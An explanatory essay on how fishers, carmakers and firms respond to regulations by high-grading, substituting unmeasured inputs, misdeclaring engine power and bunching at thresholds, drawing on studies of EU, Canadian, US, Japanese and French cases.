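What is thrown back depends heavily on how tight the quota is. The scientists who wrote the 2015 review also simulated a large Dutch beam trawler that catches plaice, sole and cod, with a quota only for plaice. Each week the simulated skipper decides whether to fish, where to go and which sizes of each species to keep, to maximise profit over the year. Quota used in January isn't available in October, so the researchers worked out the best decisions backwards from the last week. They took catch rates from 1970–74 logbooks, before plaice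 had a quota, and prices from 2003–07.

With a small quota, the skipper high-graded all year. As the quota grew, high-grading stopped first in the middle of the year, when prices were highest. Over-quota discarding stayed about the same whatever the quota, because it depended on how much the skipper happened to catch at the end of the year. The cheapest fish were sometimes the large ones. In the first weeks of the year, large plaice sold for less per kilogram than small ones because spawning makes their meat poorer.

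The simulated skipper could discard fish at no cost and could not lease extra quota. The model therefore shows how strong the incentive to discard is, not how much real crews discard. The researchers had no quota figures for individual boats, but boats from the Dutch port of Urk landed a median of 629 tonnes of plaice in 2013. That is towards the upper end of the simulated range of 100 to 800 tonnes, where high-grading was lower.

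Field studies have found that crews discard less when they have more quota. North Sea crews were less likely to discard megrim, a flatfish, when they had more quota for it, and Belgian crews high-graded less cod as their quota per trip rose.

High-grading should be most common where the quota is tight, the price gap between grades is wide and replacement fish are cheap to catch. Crews may also high-grade when the hold is full, even without a quota. Where discarding is banned, weak monitoring lowers the expected penalty for high-grading and makes it harder to detect, so a low recorded rate in an unmonitored fishery is little evidence that the practice is rare.

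Iceland may also have fewer discards because it lets crews legally land fish they have no quota for. They can use some of their quota for one species to cover another, at rates based on the previous year's prices. It isn't clear how much this helps. In the Gulf of Mexico, which has a simpler version of the rule, Singh and Weninger found no evidence that it reduced discards from unplanned catches.

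### Counting fish instead of weighing them

In *Should Fishing Quotas Be Measured in Terms of Numbers?*, Stoeven, Diekert and Quaas (2021) propose setting quotas by number of fish instead of weight. Suppose cod of every size sell for £3 per kilogram. Under a quota by weight, a crew earns £3 per kilogram of quota whether it lands one-kilogram or four-kilogram fish, so it has no reason to spare the small ones. Under a quota by number, a one-kilogram fish brings in £3 per unit of quota and a four-kilogram fish £12, so the crew has a strong reason to use a wider mesh and leave small fish in the sea to grow.

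A quota by number can give crews too strong an incentive to spare small fish, because crews don't take into account that a spared fish may die of natural causes before anyone catches it. Stoeven and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, such a quota leads crews to choose a wider mesh than is best for the fishery as a whole. Under a quota by weight, the mesh they choose can be too wide or too narrow.

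They modelled three large fisheries to find out which error causes the larger loss. In the models, the regulator sets the best quota it can and crews choose their own mesh size. They compared the long-run results with an ideal in which the regulator controls both the catch and the mesh. For Northeast Arctic cod, "mesh size" means the spacing of a grid in the net that lets small fish escape.

| Fishery | Mesh size, quota by weight | Mesh size, quota by number | Lost profit, quota by weight | Lost profit, quota by number |
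| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Northeast Arctic cod | 47.2% too small | 13.5% too large | 14.6% | 1.1% |
| Eastern Baltic cod | 17.5% too small | 2.5% too large | 10.1% | 0.1% |
| Northeast Atlantic mackerel | 2.6% too large | 7.3% too large | 0.3% | 2.1% |

Quotas set by number of fish rather than by weight work much better for cod, which can grow very large, than for mackerel, which grow to only about 500 grams. Mackerel above 400 grams sell for almost twice as much per kilogram as those below 350 grams, so a quota by weight already gives crews a reason to avoid small fish.

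The large losses for cod come from a model in which governments have abolished the net rules that now protect young fish, so they don't describe today's fisheries. The proposal would mainly save the cost of making and enforcing those rules. Counting the fish should be feasible, since many crews and processors already gut cod one by one, and Norwegian mackerel boats have counted fish while pumping them aboard. Changing the international agreements that divide quotas by weight could be harder.

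A more serious problem is high-grading, in which crews discard small fish to save quota for larger ones. In the model, crews select fish only through the mesh, not on deck, so there are no discards. But if each fish uses one unit of quota, a small fish on deck is worth even less to the crew than under a quota by weight. Stoeven and colleagues accept that the incentive to discard could grow, and that enforcing a ban might require observers or cameras on every boat. They reply that quotas by weight need the same enforcement, and that governments could pay for it with what they save on inspecting nets.

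A quota set by the value of the catch has the opposite weakness, because in this model, where crews choose their nets, it would remove any reason to spare small fish. For cod, the case for setting the quota in numbers of fish depends on whether anyone can see what crews throw back.

### The EU landing obligation

The European Union has tried to apply its quotas to all the fish that crews catch, not just the fish they land. Its *landing obligation*, phased in from 2015 and applied in full from 2019, requires crews to keep and record their catch of species with catch limits, and to count it against their quota. If crews obeyed, they would gain nothing from high-grading.

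The rule also gives crews a new reason to discard. A crew that runs out of quota for one species can no longer legally throw that species back, so it may have to stop fishing for every species caught alongside it. Fisheries managers call the species whose quota has run out a *choke species*. To reduce the problem, the EU lets countries swap quotas and grants exemptions. For example, crews may discard species that are likely to survive, and in some fisheries they may discard up to 5% of the annual catch where avoiding or handling unwanted fish would be too difficult or costly.

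Compliance has been poor. The European Commission's *Sustainable fishing in the EU* (2026) describes illegal, unrecorded discarding as prolific. It cites a study finished in April 2025, which found that the landing obligation had not helped eliminate discards or brought any relevant change in how crews fished or what they caught. The study attributed this to the many exemptions, weak monitoring, a lack of incentives to comply and little support from the industry. CINEA, the EU agency that managed the study, mentions isolated successes in reducing discards. The Commission's evaluation of its whole fisheries policy, published in April 2026, also partly blamed weak implementation, according to The Brussels Times' *EU fisheries policy falls short as fish stock recovery lags* (2026).

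The study found that data on discards under the exemptions were poor, so nobody knows exactly how much crews throw back. But Commission audits and the EU's fisheries control agency also point to widespread discarding.

Most countries still rely on inspections at sea and in port, and on aircraft. Crews are unlikely to discard illegally in front of an inspector, and the control agency calls illegal discarding "almost undetectable" during the short time that an inspector is on board. An inspector in port sees only the fish that the crew kept. Some discards are legal, and nobody can reliably identify the species and size of fish going overboard from an aircraft to tell which ones are.

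The Commission began legal proceedings against Belgium, France, Ireland, the Netherlands and Spain for failing to enforce the rule. According to its report *on the application of Council Regulation (EC) 1224/2009* (2026), it closed them in 2024 because the EU had adopted new control rules, not because discarding had stopped. The new rules require fishing vessels at least 18 metres long that pose a high risk of breaking the landing obligation to carry cameras by 10 January 2028. The Commission is still deciding how to identify high-risk vessels.

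The Commission estimates that the cameras will cover a relatively small share of the EU's roughly 69,000 vessels but a much larger share of the fish they land. Trials in several countries suggest that cameras control discards effectively. In the EU, Denmark and the Netherlands have so far used them in small projects, but not for enforcement.

Cameras make discarding harder to hide, but they don't make small fish more valuable or give a crew more quota. If the cameras work, choke species will become a bigger problem, because crews can no longer throw away over-quota fish unseen. The 18-metre threshold may also affect boat design, since an owner who doesn't want cameras now has a reason to order a boat slightly shorter than that.

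## Substitution towards what the rule does not measure

Governments have often limited boats, engines or days at sea instead of the catch itself. An owner who is not allowed to add a second boat can replace the first with a bigger one.

Substitution doesn't always defeat a rule. Suppose the rule makes an owner give up one unit of the measured input, which would have done an amount of harm *h*₁. To get the same work done, the owner adds *s* units of an unmeasured input, each of which does harm *h*₂. The rule has then reduced the harm by

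*h*₁ − *s* × *h*₂.

If a retired boat would have caught 100 tonnes from a depleted stock, and stronger engines let the owner's other boats catch 90 tonnes more, the rule reduces the catch by only 10 tonnes. The owner will make the swap only if the engines cost less than the retired boat was worth. So substitution defeats a rule when the substitute is cheap enough for many people to use and does about as much harm as what it replaces.

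### Measured and unmeasured work

Employers have a similar problem when they can measure only part of a job. Holmstrom and Milgrom modelled this problem in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991). One of their examples is the dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' scores on tests that cover basic skills but not creative thinking.

Let *t*₁ be the effort a teacher puts into basic skills and *t*₂ the effort she puts into everything else. The school gains *B*(*t*₁, *t*₂), and the teacher bears a personal cost *C*(*t*₁ + *t*₂) that depends only on her total effort. Her pay is *β* + *αx*, where *β* is a fixed salary, *x* is the test score (*t*₁ plus random error) and *α* is the bonus per point.

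An extra hour takes the teacher the same effort whichever task she spends it on, but it raises her pay only if she spends it on basic skills. With any bonus above zero, she therefore spends all her time on *t*₁ and none on *t*₂. With no bonus, she doesn't mind how she divides her time. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people will do some work for a fixed wage, so the school can ask her for a sensible mix. They prove that if the job is worth nothing without the unmeasured task, the best contract of this kind has no bonus, even if the other task can be measured perfectly.

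Tasks may also compete only partly for a person's effort. Holmstrom and Milgrom have a more general formula for this case, and if the score contains no random error it reduces to

*α* = *B*₁ − *B*₂ × (*C*₁₂ / *C*₂₂).

*B*₁ and *B*₂ are what the school gains from a little more of each kind of effort. The fraction, which depends on how burdensome the teacher finds different combinations of the two, is the amount of unmeasured effort she drops for each extra unit of measured effort. Suppose a unit of basic teaching is worth £10 to the school and a unit of the rest £12. If each extra unit of basic teaching displaces half a unit of the rest, the right bonus is £10 − £6 = £4. If it displaces a whole unit, the right bonus is −£2, and the school would do better to discourage test preparation. If doing more of one task makes the other easier, the fraction is negative and the bonus should exceed £10.

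The formula has the same form as *h*₁ − *s* × *h*₂. A tax or limit on a harmful input in effect rewards people for using less of it, and the value of that reward depends on what they use instead.

Holmstrom and Milgrom offer suggestive but not strong evidence. For example, contracts for home renovation rarely reward finishing on time, while contracts for commercial buildings often do. They think the difference arises because commercial buyers can check quality more easily, but they accept that homeowners' frequent changes of plan could also explain it.

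One remedy in the model is to restrict the competing activities directly, but the regulator then has to keep finding them, as the Canadian government discovered.

### Salmon boats in British Columbia

In December 1968 Canada's fisheries minister, Jack Davis, announced a plan to limit the number of boats fishing for salmon off British Columbia. At first, an owner could replace a licensed boat with one of any size. According to *A History of Pacific Fisheries Policy*, within two years owners had replaced 76 boats, able to carry 186 tons in all, with 76 boats able to carry 596 tons. The new boats were worth $1,773,000 in total, compared with $174,000 for the old ones.

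In 1970 the government ruled that a new boat could have no more tonnage than the boat it replaced, and it later limited length as well. Neither limit worked well. About 85% of the salmon boats were too small to need an official tonnage survey, so officials could check only their length. On larger boats the official tonnage included space outside the hold, so designers could enlarge the hold without raising the total.

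Owners could also combine the licences of several small boats into one licence for a larger boat. Some used this to replace gillnetters, which hang nets for fish to swim into, with seiners, which encircle whole schools and catch far more. The government banned the practice, and in 1977 it tried to stop new seiners from joining the fleet. The rules still did not limit engine power, hull design, electronics or machinery for hauling nets. Economists call investment in such unrestricted features *capital stuffing*.

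The number of boats landing salmon fell from 6,104 in 1969 to 4,707 in 1980, but the fleet's capacity had doubled or tripled by 1982. The boats' value rose by almost 500% after inflation between 1969 and 1982. This overstates the investment in them because it includes the market price of the licences, which had become valuable partly because they were scarce.

The licence rules didn't cause all of this growth. Salmon and herring prices were high in the 1970s, and many seiners fished for both, so their owners had reason to want bigger holds. The federal government also gave Pacific fishers $133 million in aid between 1974 and 1981, twice as much as in the previous two decades. *A History of Pacific Fisheries Policy* considers it highly likely that capacity would have grown even more without the plan. The 76 replacement boats are better evidence of substitution than the long-run growth, since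 they appeared so soon after the limit. But owners often replace an old boat with a bigger one anyway, and there was no similar fleet without a limit to compare them with.

Davis wanted to raise fishers' incomes by cutting the cost of catching the same salmon. A dollar spent on an unnecessary engine was as wasteful as one spent on an unnecessary boat, so shifting spending from boats to engines saved nothing. The salmon were protected separately, by officials who closed fishing areas when they thought too few fish were getting through to spawn. A more powerful fleet made the closures harder to judge, but it did not necessarily kill more fish.

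The government was still trying to shrink the fleet in the 1990s. *Fleet Reduction in British Columbia's Commercial Salmon Fisheries* (Muse, 1999) describes a 1996 plan under which the government tied each licence to an area and a type of gear, and spent C$80 million buying licences back.

### A halibut season of six days

Halibut regulators set a yearly catch limit for the whole fleet, not for individual boats, and closed the fishery when they expected the fleet to reach it. A crew could take a larger share only by catching fish faster than the others. As crews got faster, the season got shorter, which made speed even more valuable.

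In 1979 Canada limited its halibut fleet to 435 licensed boats. The following year the fleet took 65 days to catch 5.7 million pounds, according to Sporer's *Initial Allocation of Transferable Fishing Quotas in Canada's Pacific Marine Fisheries*. In 1990 it caught 8.5 million pounds in six days. The daily catch had risen about 16-fold, although the number of active boats never went above 435. Crews had adopted automatic baiting machines and hooks that snap quickly onto the line. Halibut were also more plentiful by then, so the equipment can't account for the whole increase.

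The United States had no limit on the number of boats. By 1990, 4,270 American vessels were landing halibut and the season in most areas lasted only a few days, according to Hoag, Peltonen and Sadorus (1993), in *Regulations of the Pacific Halibut Fishery, 1977–1992*. The two fisheries differed in other ways, but a cap on boats wasn't enough to prevent the race. In 1987 the halibut commission, which the two countries run jointly, introduced limits on each boat's catch per opening. At first every boat in an area had the same limit, but in 1988 the commission began setting higher limits for bigger boats in most areas, which gave owners another reason to want a bigger boat.

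A race to catch a fixed total wastes money but does not harm the stock, provided the fleet stays within the total. The Canadian fleet exceeded its total in every year from 1979 to 1990 except 1980, because officials could not close such a short season at the right moment. Crews also fished in dangerous weather and wasted large amounts of other species.

Canada gave each boat its own quota in 1991. By the end of the decade, the season lasted nine months, and the fleet had exceeded its total quota only once, by 0.9% in 1999. The faster gear was still available, but using it no longer gave a crew a bigger share of the catch.

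### Declared and real engine power

The European Union limits the engine power and *gross tonnage* of each country's fishing fleet. Gross tonnage measures a boat's enclosed volume, not its weight. The active fleet is currently well below the tonnage limits. Burant's (2026) report for the campaign group Seas At Risk, *Can the EU Fishing Fleet Be Decarbonised Without Raising Capacity Ceilings?*, puts its gross tonnage at less than 1.2 million, compared with a combined limit of about 1.67 million.

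Tonnage also includes space that isn't used for catching fish. Batteries and methanol tanks take up more room than diesel tanks, so a cleaner boat may use more of the allowance with the same nets. Some in the industry want higher ceilings for this reason, but Burant calculates that even an ambitious switch to cleaner fuels would fit under every national ceiling except Poland's.

Engine power is harder to check than volume because a mechanic can lower an engine's maximum output for its certificate and raise it again afterwards. Lowering the maximum output, called *derating*, is legitimate if it lasts. The European Commission's *Technical guidance for the monitoring, certification and verification of engine power* (2025) recommends seals or electronic locks to make sure it does.

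Consultants for the Commission checked the declared engine power of 68 vessels from 14 countries. They fitted gauges to the propeller shaft to measure its twisting force and speed, which together give its power. *EU Report on Fishing Vessel Engine Power* (Siggins, 2019) reports that measured power exceeded certified power in 51% of the checks. The consultants found indirect signs of a breach on another 16% of vessels. On one Irish vessel, for example, someone had tampered with the engine settings before the test, and the master refused to run the propeller at more than 72% of its full pitch.

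The 51% isn't an estimate for the whole EU fleet. The consultants had instructions to follow up complaints about some Spanish vessels and one Irish one, which probably raised the figure. They also suspected that local authorities had warned some Irish owners early, which would have lowered it. The campaign group Oceana alleges a much larger gap on 50 Spanish vessels in the Mediterranean, which it says had a total of 32,980 horsepower but only 14,393 on their certificates.

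Under a plain limit on days at sea, an owner can fit a stronger engine and tow a bigger net each day. To prevent this substitution, some EU rules limit *kilowatt-days*, which are engine power multiplied by days at sea. These limits can make measurement gaming through false power certificates more profitable. An owner with an allowance of 30,000 kilowatt-days may fish for 100 days by declaring 300 kilowatts, or for 150 days by declaring 200. From 10 January 2028 the EU will require continuous monitoring of engine power on some high-risk vessels, according to EU Reporter.

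### American cars and light trucks

The fuel economy law that the US Congress passed in 1975 allows light trucks to use more fuel than cars. At the time, light trucks made up about a fifth of new vehicles, and many were used for work. Each manufacturer had to meet one fuel economy average for its cars and a lower one for its light trucks, set at 27.5 and 20.7 miles per gallon for the 1996 to 2004 model years.

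Suppose a company sells equal numbers of a small car that does 31 miles per gallon, an estate car that does 24 and a pickup that does 19. Regulators average the fuel used per mile, which gives about 27.1 miles per gallon for the two cars and 19 for the pickup, the company's only truck. Both averages fall short of their standards. If the company alters the estate just enough to make it legally a truck, its car average rises to 31 and its truck average to 21.2. It then meets both standards without saving any fuel.

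These changes were possible because the law defined a truck by its physical features. A vehicle could qualify if its rear seats came out to leave a flat cargo floor, or if it had four-wheel drive and enough ground clearance. Chrysler's PT Cruiser, a small car with removable rear seats, counted as a truck. Subaru raised the Outback for the 2005 model year, and it then counted as a truck too.

By the early 2020s light trucks, which now include most sport utility vehicles (SUVs), made up more than three-fifths of new vehicles. It is much less clear how much of that shift the rules caused. A National Research Council committee concluded in 2002 that the easier standard had encouraged manufacturers to develop and promote minivans and SUVs, but other factors seemed at least as important. Petrol was cheap for most of the late 1980s and 1990s, and many families liked the space and high seats. When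 petrol prices jumped in 2008, buyers moved back towards cars, even though trucks still had the easier standard. SUVs have also become very popular in Europe, which has no separate truck standard for them.

Regulators later replaced the single average with targets that depend on a vehicle's *footprint*, the area of the rectangle between the points where its four wheels touch the ground. These targets applied to all cars and light trucks from the 2011 model year. Bigger vehicles get easier targets, so a company can't comply simply by selling smaller ones, which regulators feared would be less safe. A company can still benefit from making a vehicle lighter, whereas Japan's weight-based targets removed much of that benefit.

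But footprint targets also reward size. Under the formula for 2012 cars, the target was 33.4 miles per gallon for a footprint of 45 square feet and 32.8 for 46. Adding that square foot to a typical car would take about six centimetres of extra length between the axles. Whitefoot and Skerlos (2012) simulated how manufacturers would redesign their vehicles. In most of their simulations, average size rose by between 2% and 32%, which reduced the expected improvement in fuel economy by 1 to 4 miles per gallon. The range is wide because the result depends on how much buyers value size compared with acceleration. Actual footprints grew by only a few per cent over the following decade, and part of that growth came from buyers who were switching to larger types of vehicle anyway.

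The standards now have little force. In July 2025 Congress cut the penalty for missing them to zero, and regulators told manufacturers they would owe nothing for model years from 2022 onwards. In December 2025 regulators proposed lowering the average required by 2031 from about 50 miles per gallon to 34.5. They also proposed counting many small SUVs as cars from 2028, which would make it harder to escape the car standard with a few design changes. But without a penalty, manufacturers have little to gain from reclassifying vehicles.

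### When substitution is the purpose of the rule

Sometimes a regulator wants people to substitute. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to phase out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which were used in refrigerators and spray cans and were destroying the ozone layer. Manufacturers eventually replaced many of them with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do the same job and do almost no harm to ozone. This means *h*₂ in the earlier formula was close to zero, so a cheap substitute helped the rule succeed.

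Switching from CFCs to HFCs greatly reduced the warming caused by each kilogram, but did not eliminate it. Over a century, a kilogram of CFC-12 warms the planet about as much as 10,900 kilograms of carbon dioxide, and a kilogram of HFC-134a, a common replacement, about as much as 1,430. The use of HFCs grew quickly, and in 2016 governments agreed to phase them down too. Many household refrigerators now use isobutane, which has very little effect on either ozone or the climate.

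Other substitutes may be no safer than what they replace. Bisphenol A, a chemical in some plastics and till receipts, can mimic a hormone. When concern about it grew, some manufacturers switched to the closely related bisphenol S, which laboratory studies have since found to have similar hormonal effects. A regulator who tracked only bisphenol A would count the switch as a success despite these effects.

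To tell the two kinds of substitution apart, a regulator needs to know how much of the substitute people use and how much harm each unit does. Sales figures show only how much people use. Measuring the harm requires separate tests, like those toxicologists ran on bisphenol S. Similarly, if an AI developer trains a model with less computation but lets it use more when it answers, the regulator needs to test whether the resulting system is as dangerous as one trained with more.

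Better still, the regulator can measure the underlying quantity across everything people might switch to. For fuel economy, this is the fuel burned by cars and trucks together, because both class averages can improve while total consumption stays the same. Even a fall in the total could come from higher petrol prices, so the regulator also needs to estimate what would have happened without the rule. It can base this estimate on a similar group that the rule doesn't cover, if members of that group face the same prices and buy for the same reasons.

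## Bunching on the favourable side of a threshold

A notch can help a regulator estimate what people would have done without the rule, because it gives those near the threshold a strong reason to move and does not affect those far from it. Researchers use the cases far from the threshold to estimate how many would normally lie close to it, then compare that estimate with the actual number.

### Why a notch creates a pile-up and a gap

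Suppose the owner of anything that measures 1,000 units or more must pay £100, and that changing the measurement by *d* units costs 0.01 × *d*² pounds. Small changes are cheap under this formula and large ones are expensive. An owner who would otherwise choose 1,050 units can get under the line for about £25, which is well worth it to save £100. Starting from 1,090 units, the move costs about £81 and still pays. Starting from 1,110 units it would cost £121, so the owner stays put and pays the charge. The break-even distance is where

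0.01 × *d*² = 100,

or 100 units. Everyone who would have been between 1,000 and 1,100 therefore moves to just under 1,000, which leaves a gap above the line and a pile-up below it. If two owners would have chosen each value, about 200 of them join the pile-up, and they spend an average of £33 each to avoid the charge. Raising the charge to £400 would only double the width of the gap, because the cost of moving rises with the square of the distance.

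Suppose the threshold is instead a kink, where owners pay £1 for every unit above 1,000. Each owner above the line cuts back until removing one more unit would cost more than £1, which happens after 50 units. Owners within 50 units of the line stop when they reach it, so there is still a pile-up at 1,000. But an owner at 1,080 comes down to 1,030 and one at 1,200 to 1,150, so no gap opens above the line. Most of the owners who respond may be far above the line.

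In real data the gap above a notch is rarely empty, because some people don't know about the threshold and others can't move below it or would find it unusually costly to do so.

### How researchers count the excess

We can also run the calculation backwards to find an unknown cost of moving. If we saw 200 extra cases just under the line, where two per unit would be normal, we could infer that people had moved from up to 100 units away. Since those who moved furthest spent £100, the cost of moving *d* units must be about 0.01 × *d*².

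The economist Emmanuel Saez applied this reasoning to bunching at kinks in the US tax schedule to estimate how strongly Americans respond to income tax. Henrik Kleven and Mazhar Waseem did the same with notches in Pakistan's income tax. Ito and Sallee (2014), in *The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation*, adapted these methods to Japanese cars.

Japan has set fuel economy targets by weight since 1979. The targets fall in steps as weight increases. Under the schedule that applied until 2008, a car of 1,510 kilograms had a target of 13 kilometres per litre, while a car of 1,520 kilograms had one of 10.5. Each company had to meet the average of the targets for the cars it sold. The heavier side of each threshold was therefore the favourable one, and a manufacturer could lower the average it had to meet by adding a few kilograms to a model just below a threshold.

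Ito and Sallee used government records of every new model sold in Japan from 2001 to 2013, about 1,100 to 1,700 a year. They counted the models in each 10-kilogram weight range and fitted a smooth curve to the counts, leaving out the ranges at the steps. They then used the curve to predict the number of models in those ranges. At 1,520 kilograms, in 2001–08, the curve predicted about 104 models and the records contained about 389, an excess of 285.

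This first estimate of the excess is slightly too high. Without the steps, the extra models at 1,520 kilograms would have been lighter. Their absence reduces the counts just to the left, which lowers the curve. Ito and Sallee corrected for this by raising the curve over the step to the left until the total number of models under it matched the total in the records. Changing the curve changes the excess, so they repeated the calculation until the two agreed. The figures above include this correction.

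The result assumes that the distribution would have been smooth without the rule. If engineers had another reason to favour 1,520 kilograms, the method would wrongly count those models as a response to the rule. The government moved most of the steps in 2009, which makes Japan a good test of this, and the pile-ups moved with the steps.

There was no visible gap to match the pile-ups. The models missing from the left of the 1,520-kilogram line came from a range 250 kilograms wide, about 11 from each group, so their absence is harder to see by eye than the spike.

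### How much weight manufacturers added

Ito and Sallee estimate that manufacturers added an average of 110 kilograms, or roughly a tenth of the car's weight, to about 10% of models to reach a step. A University of Chicago news release, *Size-based standards incentivize automakers to increase size of cars, study finds* (High 2018), gives the same two figures for the journal version (Ito and Sallee 2018). The weight estimate is probably too low, because the method assumes that no car moved up by more than one step.

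Extra weight makes a car burn more fuel, which works against the purpose of the rule, and makes the car more dangerous to other people. To put a value on that danger, Ito and Sallee used Anderson and Auffhammer's estimate that an extra 1,000 pounds (454 kilograms) raises the chance that a car will be involved in a death during its lifetime by 0.09 percentage points. For 110 kilograms, the increase is about 0.02 points. When preventing one death is valued at $9.3 million, a fairly standard figure, the loss is $2,026 per affected car. If 10% of the 5 million cars sold each year are affected, the annual loss is about $1.0 billion, and each year's new cars cause roughly 100 extra deaths before they are scrapped.

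Those dollar figures come from the September 2014 draft. In a February 2014 draft, Ito and Sallee put the loss at $1,525 per affected car and $686 million a year. The figures differ partly because the earlier draft estimated a weight gain of about 100 kilograms and implied about 450,000 affected cars instead of 500,000. Both totals are also rough because they treat the 10% as a share of cars sold, when it is a share of models, each counted once regardless of sales. The true loss would be larger if manufacturers mostly adjusted their best-selling models, and smaller if they mostly adjusted rare ones.

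### Using a subsidy to estimate costs

To judge whether the weight-based targets were worse than the alternatives, Ito and Sallee needed more than the pile-up in weight. They also needed to know how much it costs to change a car's weight and fuel economy, which they estimated using a subsidy introduced in 2009. Buyers received about $1,000 for any model that met the new fuel economy target for its weight, or about $700 if it was a *kei* car, a very small car with an engine below 0.66 litres. A manufacturer could make a model qualify by improving its fuel economy, by making it heavier so that it faced an easier target, or by doing both.

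Ito and Sallee matched 675 models sold in 2008 with their 2012 versions. Most of the ordinary cars that gained the subsidy became both heavier and more efficient, and most ended up just past the subsidy threshold. The kei cars that gained it mostly became more efficient and slightly lighter. The steps are almost flat at kei-car weights, so makers of kei cars had little to gain from adding weight. This contrast is further evidence that the steps caused the weight gains, though kei-car buyers may also care more about fuel economy.

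Each car model started at a different distance from qualifying for the subsidy, and its maker's choice is evidence of what the changes cost. If a manufacturer could have qualified by adding 50 kilograms but improved the engine instead, improving the engine was probably cheaper. If it did neither, both options probably cost more than the subsidy was worth. Ito and Sallee assumed, as in the simple model above, that costs rise with the square of each change, and fitted a cost formula to all 675 choices. In their simplest version, changing a car's weight by 100 kilograms costs about $1,600, roughly as much as changing its fuel use by one litre per 100 kilometres. These costs include any loss to buyers who preferred the car as it was.

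They then used the formula to compare three rules that would each cut average fuel use by 0.76 litres per 100 kilometres, or about 10%:

| Rule | Average cost per car | Average weight added |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Targets that depend on weight | $1,843 | 33 kg |
| The same target for every car | $3,590 | 0 |
| The same target, with trading of credits | $731 | 0 |

A single target is expensive because many small cars already meet it without improving, while large cars have to improve enormously. Easier targets for heavy cars spread the improvements more evenly. Trading spreads them better still, because the maker of an efficient car can improve it further and sell the surplus to a company for which the same improvement would cost more.

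The weight-based rule performed better than a single target without trading, even though manufacturers manipulated it and added weight accounted for nearly 30% of its cost. The table leaves out accidents, but if we value them at the rate Ito and Sallee used, 33 kilograms of added weight adds only about $600 per car, and the ranking stays the same. Bunching shows that people responded to the threshold, but not that the rule failed or that the regulator would have done better without the threshold.

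The comparison makes the weight-based rule look better than it is. Ito and Sallee simulated rules that every model has to meet, whereas Japanese companies only had to meet an average across their cars, which already let them focus on the models that were cheapest to improve. Ito and Sallee also assumed that buyers' tastes stay the same and that no models enter or leave the market. When they accounted for how the company averages affect manufacturers' choices, all three costs roughly doubled, but their order did not change. According to High, the published version found that weight-based targets cost twice as much as a single target with trading, but less than a single target without it.

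### The American gas guzzler tax

In Japan manufacturers changed weight, which the government had not set out to regulate, but under the American gas guzzler tax they changed fuel economy, as the government intended. Manufacturers have paid this tax since 1980 on passenger cars with poor fuel economy. Between 1991 and 2009, the tax increased in steps as fuel economy fell, with most steps one mile per gallon apart. For example, the tax was $4,500 on a car rated at 14.5 miles per gallon and $5,400 on one rated at 14.4.

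Sallee and Slemrod (2010), in *Car Notches*, counted 150 taxed models just above a step in those years and 99 just below. If manufacturers had ignored the steps, the two numbers would have been about equal, and a difference this large would arise by chance less than once in a thousand times. Models with higher sales were more likely to be on the favourable side, as we would expect if redesigning a car has a fixed cost that can be spread over more sales. The exceptions were mostly very expensive, powerful cars whose buyers may not have cared about a few hundred dollars.

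Sallee and Slemrod also looked for bunching among vehicles where the tax gave carmakers no reason to create it. Light trucks with similar fuel economy were exempt, and cars above 22.5 miles per gallon owed nothing. Neither group bunched at the ratings ending in .5, where the tax changed for other cars.

A manufacturer usually learns a car's exact rating only a few months before production, too late to redesign the engine. It can still fit different tyres, use a thinner lubricant or cover parts of the underside to smooth the flow of air. These changes save some fuel, so the bunching was at least partly real compliance. But because the tax changed in steps, the reward was uneven. Raising a rating from 14.4 to 14.5 miles per gallon saved $900 in tax, while raising it from 13.6 to 14.4 saved nothing. If $900 is the right tax for a whole mile per gallon, the improvement from 14.4 to 14.5 was worth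 about $90 to society, and a smooth schedule would have cut the tax by that amount. Under the stepped schedule, a manufacturer could sensibly spend several hundred dollars per car on it. Sallee and Slemrod conclude that, on balance, these last-minute adjustments cost more than they were worth.

Some of the adjustments may have saved less fuel on the road than in the test. Several cars with manual gearboxes force the driver to shift from first gear straight to fourth at certain speeds. Car enthusiasts generally believe that manufacturers added this feature to reduce the tax, and other companies sell kits that claim to disable it. A car with such a kit keeps its favourable rating but may lose the fuel saving, and it appears at the same point in the distribution of ratings as a car with better tyres. Repeating the test until it gives a good result is less of a worry, because manufacturers must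 report every valid test and the rating is the average of the results.

Bunching can also occur at a threshold that carries no tax. American law requires every new car to have a label showing its fuel economy in city and motorway driving, rounded to a whole number, so 29.49 miles per gallon appears as 29 and 29.50 as 30. Sallee and Slemrod (2012) report that manufacturers adjusted cars to reach the next whole number on these labels, which suggests that they expected buyers to notice.

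### French firms with just under 50 employees

Many French labour laws apply only to firms with at least 50 employees, and an unusually large number of firms have just under 50. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, used records of French firms from 1995 to 2007 to estimate what these laws cost. In their model, better managers run larger firms, so a firm that stops at 49 employees to avoid the laws should usually have grown, and the workers it doesn't hire end up in less productive firms or without a job.

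In the model, the laws cost firms as much as a 2.3% tax on labour would. The published version, *Firm size distortions and the productivity distribution*, puts the loss to the whole economy at 3.4% of GDP, but the loss would be only 1.3% if wages could fall freely to offset the cost of the laws.

The size of the loss also depends on whether the firms with 49 employees are really that small. A firm could stay below 50 by stopping hiring, using agency workers, splitting itself into two companies or declaring fewer employees than it has. All of these produce the same spike, and researchers can separate them only by comparing records that firms fill in for different purposes. In France, the spike just below 50 is much sharper in the figures that firms declare for tax than in payroll records, which list individual workers. Some of the difference may come from different ways of counting part-time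 and temporary staff, but the difference suggests that a good deal of the bunching was in reported rather than actual employment.

If so, an estimate that treats those firms as actually small overstates France's lost output, since the unreported workers were there all along. The laws would also protect fewer workers than they should. Inspectors could fix under-reporting by checking payrolls, but getting firms to stop avoiding growth requires changing the threshold or the duties attached to it.

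### When no pile-up appears

People can respond strongly to a threshold without bunching beside it, for example by leaving the group the rule covers. The gas guzzler tax exempted light trucks, so a car redesigned as a truck would drop out of the distribution of cars instead of adding to the bunching. In the mid-1980s, as the tax began to reach cars rated at 20 miles per gallon, those cars lost market share sharply while trucks with similar fuel economy gained it. Sallee thinks manufacturers were designing vehicles to count as trucks, although minivans were becoming popular for other reasons.

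Bunching can also be missing from official records. The American tax authority publishes ratings only for cars that owe the tax, so its list stops just short of 22.5 miles per gallon, where the tax falls to zero, and leaves out any cars bunched on the untaxed side. Sallee and Slemrod therefore had to reconstruct the ratings of untaxed cars from the government's test results. They estimated that, for 1998 to 2007, 57% of the models within one mile per gallon of the threshold would normally have been on the untaxed side, but 82% were. More than half of the models that would have fallen short seem to have crossed the threshold, the largest response they found.

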